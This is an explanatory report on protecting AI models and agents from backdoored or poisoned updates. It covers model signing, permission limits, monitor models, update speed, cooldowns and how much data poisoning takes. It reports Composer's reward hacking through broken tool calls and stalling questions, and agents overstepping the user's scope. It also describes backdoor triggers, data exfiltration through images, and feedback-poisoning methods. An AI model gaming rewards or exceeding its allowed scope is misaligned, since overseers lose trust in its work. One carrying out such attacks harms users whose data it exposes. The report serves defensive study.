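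A signature on the original model may not cover the version that people run. Users who run open models on their own computers often choose a smaller, "quantized" copy, which stores each weight with less precision. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes this copy. That person can sign it, but a dishonest one could add a backdoor before signing. To confirm that the copy is faithful, somebody else would have to repeat the quantization and get an identical file.

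Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded all the information the paper's procedure required. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They matched one exactly using only what the publisher's pages disclosed, and seven after adding two missing details: a build setting that affects rounding and a list of how heavily the publisher had compressed each part. The problem is therefore largely one of record-keeping, and publishers could fix much of it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, shows what is achievable, since independent builders can reproduce more than 96% of its packages exactly.

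Tampering can also happen after the file passes its checks. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers a report from the security firm Eclypsium on how an attacker who controls a computer's low-level software could alter a model while it runs.

The hardest problem for this view is data from the public. A company can keep a signed record of the words on a web page on a certain day, but those words may still come from an anonymous attacker. It can also record which account gave a response a thumbs-up, but not whether the user meant it, so attackers could still poison the model through feedback. A strict ban on untraceable data would exclude much of the web and most of the data that makes a pipeline like Cursor's useful.

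Supporters of source control reply that they never offered signatures as proof of safety. CoSAI argues that signed claims make people accountable, and it tells producers to test their models as well. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to compromise several systems, such as the one that builds the model and the one that issues signing identities. If a model turns out to be biased or backdoored, investigators can trace its history to find the bad data or the compromised step, and users can stop trusting the signer. For public data, the same records at least let people find and remove a bad contribution later.

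Accountability works well for model files and software packages, where a company can choose a few suppliers with reputations to lose. It works much less well for public data, because an attacker with a throwaway account loses nothing when a company bans the account. Accountability also begins only after somebody notices the attack.

### How widely people use signing in 2026

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that it signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM has signed its open Granite models since version 4.0, released in October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM described the 4.0 models as the first to be both cryptographically signed and certified under an international standard for AI management. IBM still calls model signing an experimental feature. Google's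 Kaggle has a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them.

A current figure for the share of all public models that are signed is harder to find. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured Hugging Face, but it predates OpenSSF's tool. For source code, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion recorded code changes and found signatures on 17.6% of them. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used the certificate-based family of signatures that includes Sigstore's.

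Users also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's deployment software compares hashes automatically, but customers have to run the signature check themselves. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, warn that people may set up signing tools wrongly or skip verification when the tools are hard to use.

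## The case for limiting what a bad update can do

A company can check every signature, test every checkpoint and still install a model with a backdoor. But a model can act only through the tools its owner connects to it. If it has no way to send email, it can't email the customer list to a thief, even if an attacker has altered its weights. People who favour this approach therefore build the rest of the system to limit the harm a compromised model can do.

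Limiting a model's permissions reduces the damage a backdoor can do, even if nobody finds it. Engineers can review the list of permissions even though they can't interpret the model's weights. The same limits also protect against other kinds of failure. If an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) lacks permission to delete a database, its attempt to do so will fail whether it was caused by a poisoned update, a prompt injection or a misunderstanding.

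### Permissions enforced outside the model

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security under which each component gets only the rights its job requires. For instance, an assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs to read orders, but not to refund them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

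Permissions also have to be specific. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a banking assistant reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added text to the notice telling the assistant to redirect a different payment, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or block both. A useful rule has to check which payment the assistant is changing and who will receive the money.

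The rule should also be enforced outside the model. A system prompt might include a rule against refunding more than $50, but a backdoored model can ignore it. A payment server with the same limit will reject larger refunds whatever the model does. The owner should keep the server's rules out of the pipeline that updates the model, or an attacker who controls that pipeline could change both.

### Separating the reader from the actor

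Many agents read text from strangers and can act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that weaken the connection between reading such text and acting on it. In the strictest, the model only translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results. This blocks injections hidden in the results, but the agent can't do anything its developers didn't foresee.

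Another of the six splits a job among isolated copies of the model. If the job is to find this month's invoices, a separate copy reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a more flexible design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. One model, the planner, receives the request but not the calendar, and writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, does the formatting. Ordinary software runs the program, so a hostile calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't make the program send a second email to someone else.

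According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before each use of a tool. It could therefore block the planner's program from sending a private document to an outside address.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection reduced task completion in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, the share of professional tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That is much worse than the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributed to CaMeL, though on a different benchmark.

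On a separate set of prompt injection tests, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed hostile text to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded. This change lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Attack success varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 would have accepted the drawbacks of protection that made no difference on this test, though attackers who adapt to a model may do better than a fixed set of attacks.

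Some information can still leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the planner's program takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer. An attacker can plant text that makes the answer depend on a private note, then learn what the note contains by observing which branch runs.

These designs are built to defend against prompt injection, and they only partly protect against a bad update. A trigger in a web page or an email never reaches the planner, but one in the user's own request does, and a backdoored planner could then write a malicious program. The label checks would be the main defence in that case, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested with no such policies switched on.

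### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person, or another reliable check, supervising it. A research assistant that browses the open web could run in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers and has access to the whole inbox could send messages only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft.

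The rule is also less reliable against a backdoor than against an injection. Meta's third example is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only material from trusted authors. It satisfies the rule because hostile instructions shouldn't reach it. But a poisoned update puts the hostile behaviour in the weights, and the trigger might be a common phrase or a date. To contain a bad update, an owner would do better to restrict the agent's access to data or its power to act.

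### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each action provides less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but real users also approve 97% of permission requests.

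Users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a whole plan, and they reject 39% of plans. This suggests that owners should ask for approval rarely and save it for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's account. The request also has to show what will happen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide stolen data in an email using characters that don't appear on the screen, so even an attentive user could approve sending it.

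### A backdoored customer-service agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained shopping-support agents with a backdoor of this kind. In one recorded conversation, the trigger was an official-looking privacy notice in the customer's record. The agent sent the customer's name, address, email, payment details and order numbers to an outside server. It then completed the customer's request, and the customer thanked it.

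If a furniture shop with two million customers installs an update containing a similar backdoor, an attacker could activate it by typing the trigger into a chat with the shop's agent.

If the agent has full access to the shop's tools, it can look up one customer after another and upload their records to the attacker's server. It can also refund orders, cancel deliveries and change passwords. The attacker's gains depend mainly on how fast the agent works and how soon somebody notices.

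If the shop's firewall blocks all outbound connections except to the shop's own systems, the upload fails, but the agent can still print the records in the chat. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent without outside access could also delete data, take over accounts or send sensitive material through an approved email service. It could take over an account, for example, by replacing the customer's email address with the attacker's, so that the shop sends the attacker the password reset link.

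Private data can also get past the firewall through the agent's replies. If the chat window displays images, the agent can include one whose web address contains the data, and the customer's browser sends the data out when it loads the image. The shop can prevent this by removing outside links and images from replies.

With read-only access and the network still blocked, the agent can't issue refunds or change accounts, but it can still show the attacker other people's records. The shop therefore also has to restrict each chat to the logged-in customer's records, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. An attacker logged in as an ordinary customer would then get only their own record instead of two million. The agent could still lie to customers, for instance by giving them a fraudster's phone number.

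Making the agent read-only would also stop it from processing returns. A compromise is to let the agent request a refund and have the payment server check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is no more than they paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. A backdoored agent could still get refunds for orders that don't qualify, but it couldn't send the money to a stranger.

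### How well a second model can watch

When an agent needs broad permissions, its owner can have another model check each action before the agent takes it. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with three versions of GPT-5. The results varied widely between tasks that involved browsing websites and tasks that involved using a company's tools.

| Model acting as judge | Web: malicious actions caught | Web: false positive rate | Tool use: malicious actions caught | Tool use: false positive rate |
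|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on web tasks, but on tool use it missed every attack and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. The full GPT-5 model missed most attacks in both settings.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Sending data to another server is often a normal part of a job, and a judge can recognise it as theft only by comparing it with what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. This is especially hard in a shop, where agents handle addresses and payment details all day. But the judges also had different instructions. Those for web tasks included looking for attempts to smuggle data out, and those for tool use didn't. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the tasks themselves.

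Newer checkers do better in their developers' tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the text the agent has read, so that neither can lead the checker to approve something. The checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the later experiment with paid testers, automatic checking blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

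An independent test was much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined actions that went beyond what a task allowed, such as deleting a colleague's files during a clean-up. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

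The main problem was that the checkers didn't have the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete, and where, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In a separate comparison across nine models, extra information about the files reduced misses overall only when the rules were explicit. With both, the miss rate fell to 1%.

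This makes written permissions useful even where software can't enforce them directly. But the agents in Yang and colleagues' study overstepped by accident, and a backdoored agent might choose actions that look permitted. The checker can also share the agent's weakness. In the version of Qwen Code they tested, Qwen 3.7 Max both did the work and checked it, so a poisoned update to that model would have reached both the agent and the checker.

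### The powers that useful agents need

Critics object that the restrictions remove what makes agents useful. A coding agent has to read unfamiliar code, run it, download packages and change files, and a personal assistant is of little use if it can't combine private messages with outside information. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. Restrictions also take work to maintain, and users who find them annoying may switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

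Supporters reply that few jobs need every power at once. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant rarely needs a stranger's message to decide which actions it takes, so fixing the plan in advance would make it little less useful. Tighter limits also don't always reduce the amount of work done. Sharma and colleagues compared two defences that left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, and the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. Unneeded access is also common in practice, and a bot with more access than its job required played a part in the attack on Cline.

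The reply is strong for a customer-service agent, whose developers can list nearly everything it should do. It is weaker for a coding agent, which often has to decide what to do next from what it has just read. Owners can still isolate the computer a coding agent runs on and keep important passwords away from it, but otherwise they have to rely on monitoring that misses some attacks.

Restricting a model's permissions also does little to prevent harm from its answers. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update needed no special access to encourage impulsive decisions. A backdoored coding assistant with no network connection could still write a subtle security flaw, and if a programmer accepts the code, that code will run with the finished program's permissions.

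## The case for updating quickly

People who favour quick updates point out that the old version of a model can be dangerous too. Scanning and source control both slow updates down, which makes sense if the new version is the main danger, but it also keeps the old version in use for longer. Suppose someone discovers on Monday that a certain phrase in an email makes a company's assistant forward private messages, and by Tuesday the company has retrained the assistant to ignore the phrase. If the new version then spends two weeks in review, attackers can keep using the phrase for those two weeks.

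### Why old versions become less safe

A model that stays the same gives attackers time to learn its weaknesses. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with small open models. An automated attacker used prompt injection against a model doing simulated office and banking tasks, recording which attacks worked and building new ones from them. When the model was frozen, the attack success rate rose from 27% to 66%. When the researchers retrained the model each round on the attacks that had succeeded, the rate fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds.

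Old test results can also become misleading even if the model doesn't change. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the malicious step looked like part of the user's task. The attackers' goals stayed the same, but the success rate against one defence, a filter that checks the agent's actions, rose from 8% to 54%. Real attackers may progress more slowly than the study's automated attacker, because they don't always see whether an attempt worked and a provider may notice thousands of failures.

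Attackers also move quickly against ordinary software. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time for a vulnerability to reach the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5. But attackers exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, so most fixes were less urgent than that median suggests. Still, an owner often can't tell in advance which fixes matter.

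*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an even more extreme estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, which means attacks begin, on average, a week before a fix exists. Updating quickly can't prevent those early attacks, but it affects how long they continue.

Faults are also easier to diagnose when updates are frequent. If a company ships 40 changes together and its assistant starts leaking data, engineers have 40 possible causes to check, plus 780 pairs of changes that might cause the fault only in combination. If it ships them one at a time, they can start with the latest. Frequent updates also lose less progress when reversed. Undoing one update in a five-hour cycle loses about five hours of training, whereas undoing a half-yearly release loses six months of improvements, including any security fixes.

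This advantage depends on the fault appearing soon after the update that caused it. If quality declines slightly over 50 versions, or a backdoor stays dormant for a month, the most recent change is probably not the cause.

### What live users reveal

Another reason Cursor's engineers update often is that real users expose faults a simulation would miss. Coding models usually train on simulated tasks, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model may also learn to earn rewards without doing the job properly, which is called reward hacking. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. A programmer who needs working code is harder to satisfy, so Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

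When training its model Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

The other case was harder to recognise as cheating. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

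These cases support live training less strongly than the slogan about bug reports implies. Cursor says it found the second fault through its monitoring, not through user complaints. Both faults came from how Cursor turned users' behaviour into rewards, and Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation. They report real but modest benefits. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

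Neither case involved an attacker, and the argument is much weaker against one who wants to stay hidden. Live users are good at reporting what annoys them, so a careful attacker would avoid annoying them. Suppose poisoned data teaches a coding model to add a subtle security flaw whenever a project uses one obscure library. The code still runs, so the programmer keeps it. A system that rewards the model when users keep its code would then reward the flawed code, which could strengthen the backdoor in the next round.

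A fast update cycle also helps attackers experiment. Someone who sends poisoned feedback in the morning might be able to test the resulting model that evening and adjust the next attempt. If releases came every six months, they would have to wait much longer to find out whether the attack had worked.

### Retraining against new attacks

The evidence for updating quickly is stronger when the owner already knows what the attack looks like. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a separate model to attack this agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely actions and reasoning. The attacking model can then revise the injection several times before choosing a final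 version.

In one attack OpenAI found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on newly discovered attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses such attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and train the agent against it too.

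OpenAI has trained every main model since GPT-5.3 against attacking models of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes the strongest of them. GPT-Red first trained against a group of defending models. The defenders earned rewards for resisting its attacks and finishing their tasks, so GPT-Red had to keep finding better attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

An attack that plants text imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also made one-sixth as many errors on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, so the model hadn't become safer just by refusing more work.

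GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker may do better. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several messages and limited at attacks that hide instructions in images. OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely, which is a good reason to be able to retrain models repeatedly.

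This evidence supports fixing known weaknesses quickly, but it gives less support for updating every five hours from public feedback. OpenAI generated the attacks itself and knew what it wanted the model to learn from them, whereas a pipeline like Cursor's trains partly on feedback from strangers whose motives the company can't check. A company could therefore release security fixes quickly and ordinary retraining updates more slowly.

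### Changes within pre-approved limits

Some people would rather keep high-stakes systems frozen. Doctors using a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, may want exactly the version that researchers tested. IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a consultancy's guide, quotes a definition that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019, under which a "locked" algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. Under the FDA's traditional approach, a change beyond the original authorisation would probably need a new review.

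The FDA now offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each listed change without applying again. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a 2024 version.

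A plan begins with a description of the modifications. The maker of a stroke detector might say that it will retrain the software once a year on images from newer scanners. A modification protocol explains how the maker will develop and test each new version and what result the version must achieve. For example, the software might have to find at least 95% of the strokes in 2,000 scans not used in training. The plan also contains an impact assessment, which would cover risks such as extra false alarms in older patients.

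Under this plan, the maker can't release the retrained detector if it finds only 94% of the strokes, but if it finds 96% and passes the other tests, hospitals can have it without another FDA review. A version that also detected tumours would go beyond the plan and probably need a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a new submission is necessary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A manufacturer that departs from its plan takes a serious legal risk, because US law would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded".

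The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes a provider determines in advance. It is less clear how to set limits for generative AI, which can produce a huge range of answers. In August, FDA (2026) asked for advice on regulating medical devices that use it, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely.

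A change control plan sets thresholds that each update must meet and that the manufacturer can't quietly relax later. These should help with accidental faults, but a backdoored stroke detector could still meet them. Freezing the detector would remove the risk of poisoned retraining but, like pinning, would leave any existing weakness in place.

The better choice depends partly on how many strangers can reach the system. A detector that receives images only from a hospital's own scanners gives attackers few chances to experiment. A browser agent regularly processes text written by strangers, so its situation is closer to that of the frozen model that became steadily easier to attack in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

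Customers who rent a model can't keep the same version indefinitely, because providers retire old models. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, but may give only two weeks for previews.

### Waiting a few days before installing

Owners can also wait briefly before installing a new release, so that others have time to discover whether it is malicious. Programmers call this a cooldown. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains how it works in Dependabot, a tool that automatically proposes updates to a project's software packages. Dependabot now waits at least three days by default, but it doesn't delay security fixes.

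The case for waiting rests mainly on past attacks. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) summarises William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on software packages. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to do damage. Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) reports Woodruff's estimate that a cooldown could reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub, citing a review of 21 incidents, also concludes that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have been enough in two prominent attacks.

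Without a delay, automated tools can install a bad release before anyone has looked at it. Willison (2026) relayed an analysis of an attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. Users and their software downloaded the malicious versions 46,996 times in 46 minutes.

These reviews probably make cooldowns look somewhat better than they are, because they include only attacks that somebody caught. An attacker can outlast a cooldown by planting a backdoor that stays inactive for a month. GitHub also warns that a cooldown does little against sabotage by a package's own maintainer or a compromised build system. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found 135 early adopters. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. The study measured how people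 use cooldowns and left their effectiveness to future research.

Another objection is that cooldowns work only if someone else installs the new release first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the programmer Cal Paterson complains that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. He would prefer the central package registry to hold every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. This would protect people who never configure a cooldown and give maintainers time to notice a release they hadn't authorised. Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mostly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. He agreed that a central queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to introduce now that programmers expect instant distribution.

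Waiting also delays fixes. A strict seven-day cooldown is longer than Rapid7's five-day median, so it would sometimes leave a system exposed after attacks had begun. GitHub's exemption for security fixes solves much of this problem. But any exemption gives an attacker a reason to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the owner needs some evidence that the fix is genuine.

Cooldowns work poorly for models that a company retrains itself. Outsiders can inspect a public package during the wait, but nobody outside Cursor can examine a Composer checkpoint before it goes live. Cursor could instead hold user data for a week while it looks for fake accounts, but the data would then come from a model about 34 checkpoints old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

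### What it costs to check every update

At its top speed of one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would release 1,752 updates a year. A gate with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block about 17 good updates a year, or one every three weeks. That seems tolerable, because most users would just keep the previous version for another five hours, unless the blocked update contained an urgent fix.

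The alarms could still cause trouble if real attacks are rare. Suppose two of the 1,752 checkpoints contain a backdoor and the gate catches one. Engineers would investigate about 18 alarms that year to find one attack. After a dozen false alarms, they might start approving blocked updates without much investigation, as Claude Code's testers did with permission requests.

Human testing is a bigger constraint. OpenAI calls human red teaming time-intensive and hard to scale, though it doesn't say how much it costs or how long it takes. The table below uses an illustrative cost of $10,000 per security evaluation to show how the total depends on the release schedule.

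| Release schedule | Updates a year | Good updates blocked at a 1% false positive rate | Yearly cost at $10,000 per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five hours | 1,752 | About 17 | $17.5 million |
| Daily | 365 | About 4 | $3.65 million |
| Weekly | 52 | About 1 every two years | $520,000 |
| Monthly | 12 | About 1 every eight years | $120,000 |

Automated attackers can reduce the cost of each test. In one set of scenarios, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which few companies could afford, and it doesn't let outsiders use the model. Human testers are still useful for the kinds of attack that GPT-Red handles badly.

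A five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests on every checkpoint, but not for a long human evaluation of each one. If testers spent two weeks on a single version, Cursor could build about 67 newer ones before they finished. The testers could still find weaknesses that the later versions share.

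## How much access an attacker needs to poison an update

Checking every update costs money, and the expense is easier to justify if outsiders can poison one with little effort. If an attacker needs an employee's password to poison a model, a company can protect its training data mainly by securing employee accounts. But the company has to assume that some of the data is poisoned if an attacker needs only a free account and time.

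Researchers have tested most of the ways an attacker can poison an update and measured how many documents each one takes. The number ranged from five to half a million, depending on where the poisoned documents entered and what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### Poisoning before chatbots

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. The attacker sends junk emails full of ordinary words. Users correctly mark them as spam, so at the next retraining the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts hiding legitimate mail. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

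A year later, Rubinstein and colleagues tried a slower attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector regularly relearned what normal traffic looked like. The attacker added a little extra traffic at first and slightly more in each period, until the detector accepted a volume it would once have flagged. A gate that compares each new version only with the one before it has the same weakness.

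Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could also tamper with the huge datasets used to train modern models. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a large dataset. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make an edit just before one is taken. The edit stays in that snapshot even if editors remove it from the site an hour later.

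### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker can poison an update through feedback, even though users can only rate a chatbot's answers and not write them. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. When the false one appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. If the company later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to prefer the false statement even when nobody mentions a coin.

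The attacker could simply order the model to repeat the falsehood, but the coin works better because of how the training calculates rewards. Hilel and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It scores each response by

log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old is the probability that a fixed earlier copy of the model would give that response, and p_new is the probability under the model in training. A thumbs-up pushes the score higher. If the attacker orders the model to say something, p_old might be 0.99, and the score can rise only to log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With a coin flip, p_old is about 0.5 and the score can rise to log 2, or about 0.69, so the vote has much more to teach.

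In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make a model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) were poisoned. On questions with one true and one false answer, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. When the attacker added a realistic question to the end of the coin-flip prompt, the figure reached 65%. It reached 97% when the attacker could write the model's responses directly, so being limited to voting weakened the attack but did not prevent it. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

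A model that guessed at random between two answers would choose the false one half the time, so 51% means that the model went from almost never choosing the false answer to choosing it about as often as chance. It doesn't mean that the model would produce the falsehood unprompted in half of its conversations.

Hilel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback would counteract the attack, this time using fake financial news such as a sudden 9% fall in the US stock market. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%. The extra honest feedback reduced the increase from 58 percentage points to 41, although the poisoned share of the examples fell from a third to an eleventh.

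The ordinary examples diluted the poison less than a company might hope, but they came from a dataset the model had already trained on, so it probably had little left to learn from them. Fresh feedback from real users might counteract the poison more strongly. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), and the researchers considered it relatively weak and prone to making things up.

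The experiments' biggest limitation is the share of data they poisoned. If a chatbot company trains on a million ratings at a time, poisoning 10% of them would take 100,000 ratings. One determined user could submit 200 by hand, but that would be only 0.02% of the million. The experiments don't establish whether such a small share would work.

An attacker would need to poison an even larger share of the examples to make the model write insecure code. Hilel and colleagues rewarded code that switched off the check on a website's identity when connecting to a cryptocurrency exchange. When 40% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, up from at most 3%.

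The version of *LLM Hypnosis* for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference reports that the attack also works under direct preference optimization (DPO), another common way of training on people's preferences, so switching to DPO doesn't solve the problem. A company could limit how many ratings it uses from each account and discard votes on prompts that dictate the answer. These measures would make the published attack harder, though an attacker could respond with more accounts and subtler prompts.

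### A hundred examples of an agent at work

A company that fine-tunes an agent often uses only a few thousand examples, so each one has more influence on the agent's behavior. Boisvert and colleagues, whose backdoored shopping agents stole customer records, measured how many bad examples such an attack needs. The examples were traces, step-by-step recordings of what an agent saw and did. The attacker posed as a data supplier and added traces in which the agent sent private information to an outside server as soon as a trigger appeared.

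| Task | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a shop's tools | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Using a shop's tools | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Using a shop's tools | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Browsing websites | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero for the first time |
| Browsing websites | 454 | 1% | 99% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples suggests that a company could be safe after removing most of an attacker's data, but that missing a few more examples could leave it with a backdoor that works almost every time. The exact threshold is unlikely to carry over to other models or datasets. In the browsing tests, the threshold was a larger number of examples but a smaller share of the data, so neither the number nor the share is a safe limit by itself.

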